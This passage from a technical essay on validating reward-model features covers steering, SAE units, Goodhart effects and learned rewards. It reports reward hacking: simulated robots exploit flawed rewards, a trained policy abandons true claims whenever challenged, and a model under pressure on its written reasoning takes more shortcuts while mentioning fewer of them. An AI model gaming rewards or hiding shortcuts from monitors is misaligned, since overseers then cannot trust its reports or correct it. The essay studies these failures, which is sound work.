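The response has to be nearly linear, with a slope equal to the cosine times a constant, here about 2.9. A random direction with a cosine of 0.3 would have given much the same slope as "helpfulness". The steering experiment therefore measures the cosine again on a different scale and adds no independent evidence about the concepts.

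On ArmoRM, the slopes are tiny and the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. ArmoRM has no single $w$, so the library uses the average of the model's 19 heads, although the model weights them differently for each prompt. The average poorly approximates the direction that matters for any one prompt, which could explain the variation.

Adding the vector halfway through the network would be a real test, because 16 layers would process it before it reached the head. The slope could be larger than the cosine suggests, zero, or negative.

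The labels are also doubtful because the six directions may share a component, as their cosines suggested earlier. Nadaf also built a direction for each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) from differences between preferred and rejected answers, and their pairwise cosines on Skywork ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. One would expect such overlap if each direction mostly represented "the better answer". If two directions have an equally large shared part and are otherwise unrelated, a cosine of 0.92 means that the shared part makes up 92% of each direction's squared length. Subtracting the average of the directions and measuring again would show how much of each one is specific to its label.

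Nadaf's comparisons of edited texts gave the opposite result from steering. On a handful of pairs, Skywork gave *lower* rewards to the longer, more confident or more flattering version. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. Two or three pairs per quality can't establish much, but a shared component in the directions would explain the conflict more simply, and would also explain the results for length and confidence.

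### Using safety features to alter the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features by what they reveal about the training data. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety, then trained an SAE with 16,384 units on the states three quarters of the way through each network. For every unit, they computed

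$$s_i = \frac{a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}}{a_i^{+} + a_i^{-} + C}$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the unit's total activations on chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is the average total across units, which keeps rarely active units from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the units with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and 32 units with the top rating remained.

Shi and colleagues used these units to choose which preference data to corrupt in one experiment and which to discard in another. They then trained new reward models on the altered data and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows results for the heaviest corruption and for the level of cleaning that worked best for safety.

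| Training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Corrupted at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Corrupted using reward gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Corrupted using the safety units | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Cleaned at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Cleaned using the safety units | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

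Corrupting data selected using the units lowered safety by about 20 points and left chat performance unchanged, whereas corrupting data selected using the old reward model's scores lowered both. The units clearly identify data that later safety judgments depend on. Cleaning the data produced gains of only about two points, and these are slightly inflated because the table shows the best of five levels.

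These experiments use the units only to sort the data. They don't change a feature inside a reward model, and the new models learn from scratch which properties of the text to reward. A good text classifier for refusals and abuse might sort the data just as well, although a simple attempt with GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly affected safety. The result also doesn't depend on these particular 32 units. Shi and colleagues tried 11 variations on the smaller model, changing the layer, dictionary size, number of units and similar settings, and eight lowered safety even further.

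The experiment therefore supports the label "relevant to safety" for the group but gives little evidence for the label of any one unit. For example, unit 11702 responds to text that stresses avoiding harm and promoting respect, according to GPT-4o, but Shi and colleagues list it among the units for *unsafe* behaviour because it was more active on rejected answers. One rejected answer they show refuses to give tips for a video game, on the grounds that stabbing an opponent in the back is not a positive activity. The label "excessive caution" might fit both GPT-4o's description and the unit's higher activity on rejected answers.

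Shi and colleagues also ran one small steering test, in which they multiplied the activation of a unit associated with refusing harmful requests by five. This raised the reward of the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. As with SARM's weight edits, the near-zero figure mostly shows that the unit was inactive on chat. But a quarter of the network's layers come after this SAE, so the rise of 1.04 was not guaranteed, and it is better causal evidence than Nadaf's slopes. They report the effect on a rejected answer for only one pair, in which the score did not change. Like SARM's test, this one therefore does not establish whether the unit responds to safe answers or to dangerous topics.

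### Features that look separate but have shared effects

Nobody knows for certain which texts are helpful, so it is hard to tell whether steering "helpfulness" also changed something else. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating sentences from a grammar, so each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area are known exactly. It studies SAEs and probes on two ordinary language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

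By the usual correlational measures, the SAE features looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest activation, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined selectivity as

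$$\frac{\text{size of the effect on the feature's own concept}}{\text{sum of the sizes of its effects on the other concepts}}$$

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in its training data. In every setting, the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. They were summed over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended one at a selectivity of 0.25 and about 15% as large at 0.84. The SAE design therefore mattered a good deal, and some individual features did much better than average.

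The features hardly interfere with each other. Steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 1 and past tense by 0.4, and another raises past tense by 1 and sentiment by 0.3. Together they raise sentiment by 1.3 and past tense by 1.4. The effects add up perfectly, but each feature changes both concepts. So a "safety" unit in a reward model could be active only on safety-related text and still change the reward through tone or length when someone steers it.

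These experiments used small models, simple sentences and very strong steering, and their results are themselves probe scores. Weaker steering might produce fewer side effects. But if features for something as clear-cut as past tense are not selective, we can't assume that a feature for helpfulness is.

*RAVEL*, an earlier benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), used facts instead. If a feature stands for a city's continent, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should change a language model's answer for Paris's continent to Asia but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The features were tested on Llama 2 7B with cities and other items that had not been used to find them. Swapping the whole internal state scored 40.5%, SAE features scored 48.6%, and the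 best method, which learned its features from such swaps, scored 60.1%.

Every supervised method failed to separate certain pairs of facts, such as country and language. The network may store them together. A reward model could likewise store helpfulness and correctness together, in which case the failure to find separate features would be due to the network, not the method.

### Internal states that no text produces

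An experiment on a network is informative only if the altered network still works roughly as it normally does. Multiplying an activation by five may put the network in a state that no text could produce, and the reward for that state may not be evidence of how the model scores real answers. *RAVEL* takes its replacement values from real inputs for this reason.

An intervention that uses only natural values can still combine them into an unnatural state, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the states for real texts fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that patching, SAE reconstruction and a related method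 all moved the states of real networks away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the state moves only in directions that don't affect later layers, the output stays the same. Others can activate pathways that real texts never activate, which is most troublesome when the result is the one the researcher expected. For example, a patch might raise the reward as predicted, but through a pathway that plays no part in scoring real answers.

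Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work. It measures how far a patched state lies from the states of ordinary answers and flags distant ones. It then labels a distant patch harmless if it changes the reward by less than 10% of the original gap, and "pernicious" otherwise. The distance is useful, but the size of the effect is a poor way to tell good patches from bad ones. Patching an important component should have a large effect, so the rule would cast doubt on the most important components.

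A better safeguard is to keep the change within the range seen in real answers and compare it with random changes of the same size. The earlier test on paraphrases made a similar comparison, in which random SAE units did almost as well as the selected ones.

### A causal feature can still have the wrong name

Even if an experiment passes all these tests and shows that raising a "helpfulness" feature within its natural range reliably raises the reward, the feature could still measure length. A reward model that favours long answers must represent length somehow, and steering that representation would raise the reward too. Patching and steering test the feature's effect on the reward, so they can't establish validity in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, which requires the concept to affect the feature.

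A researcher can test both links together by editing the text and holding the feature still. Say that correcting a wrong step in an answer, without changing its length, raises the reward by 2.0. The researcher then repeats the run with the feature fixed at its value for the uncorrected answer. If the reward now rises by only 0.5, the other 1.5 depended on the feature. (Redundant pathways could make this figure too low, so it is worth trying the reverse as well, giving the uncorrected answer the feature's value from the corrected one.)

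Repeating the procedure with padding tests whether the feature's name is accurate. If adding filler sentences raises the reward by 1.0 normally but by only 0.2 with the feature held fixed, the feature also accounts for most of the reward for padding. "Helpfulness" would then be a misleading name for the feature, even though the feature does cause changes in the reward.

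## What happens when a feature is optimised

Tests that add padding to an answer or correct a wrong step show how a helpfulness feature responds to variations of existing answers. Once a developer trains an assistant to score highly on the feature, the assistant writes different answers, and the test results may not hold for them. Training favours whatever scores well, so if the assistant can produce answers whose helpfulness the feature overrates, optimisation tends to lead it to them.

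Evidence that a score can sort ordinary drafts does not automatically support using it in training, which is a practical reason for Messick's view that validity belongs to a particular use of a score. How badly training can go depends largely on the nuisance.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

Suppose that a feature is the sum of helpfulness and a nuisance,

$$F = H + N$$

where $H$ and $N$ are independent, follow bell curves with mean 0, and have variances of 1 and 0.25. The feature's variance is then 1.25, and its correlation with helpfulness is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, which would look excellent in a validity study. The average helpfulness of answers with a given score is

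$$E[H \mid F] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25}\,F = 0.8\,F$$

so on average 80% of any gain from selecting on the feature is real.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If an assistant drafts 1,000 answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62, of which 2.90 is helpfulness and 0.72 is nuisance. A perfect measure would have raised helpfulness by 3.24, so the imperfect one loses only about a tenth of the possible gain.

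*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) generalises this result. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and the error's tail shrinks fast enough, as a bell curve's does, then selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit. The theorem also requires the true value to have no upper bound, which seems doubtful for helpfulness. An answer that completely solves the user's problem can't be improved much, and any further rise in its score must come from the nuisance.

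### Rare answers with extreme scores

The result depends on the shape of the nuisance's distribution, which a correlation does not measure. If we replace the bell-shaped nuisance with one that has the same variance but a heavier tail, such as a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the correlation with helpfulness is still 0.89. With ten drafts, selection also works about as well as before.

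With a million drafts, the largest nuisance is typically around 30, while the greatest helpfulness is about 4.9. The winner is almost always an answer with an extreme nuisance value, and on average it is only about 0.1 more helpful than an ordinary answer. With the bell-shaped nuisance, the gain would have been 4.3. Although nobody drafts a million answers to one prompt, reinforcement learning can make an assistant produce answers that it would previously have written less than once in a million attempts.

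El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the gap to depend on the goal, as length often depends on helpfulness. If the goal and the gap both have light tails, this dependence does not change the kind of effect. They also give an example in which only the gap has a heavy tail and optimisation goes too far.

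Developers usually try to prevent such failures by penalising an assistant for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable each answer was before and after training. The penalty works poorly against a heavy tail. In the example above, one ordinary answer in a billion has a nuisance of about 300 or more. An assistant that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 3, and the divergence is only

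$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

Shifting the whole bell curve of helpfulness to raise its average by 3 would require a KL divergence of $3^2/2 = 4.5$, or 30 times as much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* likewise concludes that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

A validity study should report the largest disagreements between the feature and the labels as well as their correlation. Capping the score also helps, because it limits how much any single answer can gain from an abnormally high value.

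### An assistant that learns to produce the nuisance

The 80% result may not hold after training, even if the nuisance has a light tail in ordinary answers. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers the assistant already writes, but reinforcement learning changes how it writes.

Suppose that each reassuring sentence at the end of an answer adds 0.5 to the nuisance part of the feature's score and lowers helpfulness by 0.1, because the user has more to read. The score then rises by 0.4 per sentence. If the assistant learns to add 20 of them, the score rises by 8 points and helpfulness falls by 2. Among answers that differ only in the number of these sentences, the feature's correlation with helpfulness is −1. If no answer in the validation data had more than two such sentences, the problem would hardly have affected the correlation there. An experiment that added one such sentence to existing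 answers could have revealed that the feature was sensitive to it, but training can repeat that edit many times.

### Robots that satisfied the reward and failed the task

Tien, He and colleagues documented this kind of failure in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used three tasks with a known true reward: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. For each task, they used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward network on them with the Bradley–Terry model, and trained a robot to maximise the network's score.

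| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The robots achieved high scores on the learned reward, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, compared with 124 for the competent robot. On the true reward, it scored −27, compared with 129 for the competent robot.

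The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the robot could get a large reward by spinning very fast. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the examples. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

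The feeding failure is a particular problem for methods that validate a feature against a list of nuisances, because the spoon's position is part of the concept and the network used it wrongly. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot.

Tien and colleagues also found that adding human-like errors to the preferences brought the learned rewards closer to the true reward on the training data, but moved them further from it on the states that the trained robots reached. Validation accuracy did not reliably predict the robots' performance either, since some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%. Penalising the robots for leaving the training distribution made performance worse, because they learned to exploit the penalty as well.

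These networks were small, with a few dozen inputs at most, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's reward models. Later work treats the problem as general. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" and relates it to a different failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, even though the reward was correct. An assistant trained on a perfectly valid feature may therefore still fail to pursue the concept.

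### Probes for factual correctness as a reward

In the most relevant experiment on language models, *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using probes of the model's internal states to supply the main reward. They estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every claim with a web search instead would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

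Prasad and colleagues first had Gemma write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, history and law. Gemini extracted some 65 claims per answer, checked them online and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used Gemini's verdicts to train one probe that finds claims and another that estimates whether a claim is false. Together, the probes form a monitor. When it flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, withdraw or correct it.

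Two further probes supplied the reward. One predicted whether Gemini would accept a withdrawal, and the other predicted whether it would accept a correction. Gemma judged whether the response was readable and specific. The probes' scores were capped at 0.95 so that no response could earn an extreme reward. The reward probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the policy (the model being trained) could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its internal states.

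After 360 training steps, the full system left 58% fewer false claims uncorrected than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31%, so training accounted for less than half of the total.

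### Did the probes still track correctness?

Prasad and colleagues evaluated the policy on new questions and used Gemini to check its claims and corrections. The figures below are averages over their three runs, for answers without inserted corrections.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Share of false claims that the monitor caught | 62% | 61% |
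| Caught claims successfully corrected or withdrawn, one attempt | 17% | 52% |
| The same, when the reward probes chose the best of 32 attempts | 31% | 55% |
| True claims, flagged by mistake, that the model stood by | 37% | 0% |

The monitor worked almost as well after training as before, even though it now read the policy's internal states instead of the original model's. This is encouraging, but training did not directly reward the policy for satisfying or evading the monitor.

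The rise in Gemini's acceptance rate from 17% to 52% is the best evidence that the policy did not merely learn to score well on the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues also found that the probes selected equally good responses whether they were applied to the policy's states or the original model's. This shows that the probes transfer between the two networks, but not that their choices are correct.

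Using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the success rate by 14 percentage points before training but by only 3 afterwards. Part of both gains comes from a majority vote on whether to correct or withdraw the claim. The probes may have become less accurate on the policy's responses, or the policy may already have learned most of what it could from them, so that its attempts differ little in quality. Human labels on the 32 attempts would distinguish these explanations.

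The last row of the table shows a gap between the reward and the concept. The reward appeared to measure fixing mistakes, but it also taught the policy to give up true claims whenever the monitor challenged them. The reward probes had been trained only on responses to false claims, and a response that stood by a claim always received no reward. When the monitor flagged a true claim by mistake, the policy could therefore get a reward only by admitting an error. The original model stood by such claims 37% of the time, and the trained policy never did. There were only about 1.3 of these claims per answer, and the 58% figure already subtracts the resulting damage.

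Prasad and colleagues ruled out several other ways of gaming the reward. The policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except for a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge.

The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, with largely the same prompts. If Gemini tends to grade confident but wrong corrections as correct, the probes would be trained to reward them, the policy would be trained to write them, and the final grading would count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, but they don't report how often people and Gemini agreed. They also acknowledge that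 the policy might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation.

In an earlier version of the project, training on a less accurate reward, Gemma's own written ratings, led the policy to make *more* false claims. The researchers did not repeat this run with the final method. In a test without training, choosing the best of 256 attempts by Gemma's ratings resolved 22% of the caught claims, compared with 34% for the probes. A developer can run this kind of test with little compute before training, and should be wary of a reward if selecting the highest-scoring attempt barely improves results as the number of attempts grows.

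### Training pressure on written reasoning

A small training run at Google shows what can happen when a signal used for monitoring also comes under training pressure, although the signal was a model's written reasoning, not a reward feature. Google analysed the run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of putting training pressure directly on that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

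Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who measured cheating by open discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

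In a comparable run without this pressure, the amount of such discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. Google could detect the problem only because it had a second measure, based on the solutions, that did not depend on the model's written reasoning.

### Testing the trained assistant's own answers

Testing an optimised feature properly requires new human ratings of the trained assistant's answers. Before training, the developer can use ordinary answers to fit a line that predicts people's ratings from the feature. After training, the developer uses the line to predict ratings for the new answers and compares these with ratings from people who don't know which version of the assistant wrote each answer. If the predicted gain is 2.9 points and the actual gain is 1.0, the other 1.9 points probably come from something the feature measures besides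 the intended concept. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, labelling 400 answers from each version gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the difference in mean rating. Repeating the test at several points during training would show when the predicted and actual gains begin to diverge.

The correlation between feature and labels is less suitable for this purpose because it falls when the answers become more alike. In the bell-curve example, it drops from 0.89 to 0.53 among the top 1% of answers, although the feature works exactly as before.

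Fresh labels have to measure the concept more directly than the old ones did. If the original annotators preferred answers that looked thorough, new annotators with the same guidelines probably will too, and an assistant that has learned to look thorough will pass. It would be better to have annotators follow the steps in an answer and record whether the problem went away, or check each factual claim against a reliable source.

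Human labels are too expensive to collect continuously, so the developer needs a second, automatic measure that is not used in training. It should use a different method and preferably different labels. Another head of the same reward model would share too many of the feature's errors.

The developer must also not use this measure to choose which version of the assistant to keep. If 20 versions are equally good and differ on the second measure only by chance, the highest of the 20 scores will average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who does choose a version this way needs new human labels for it.
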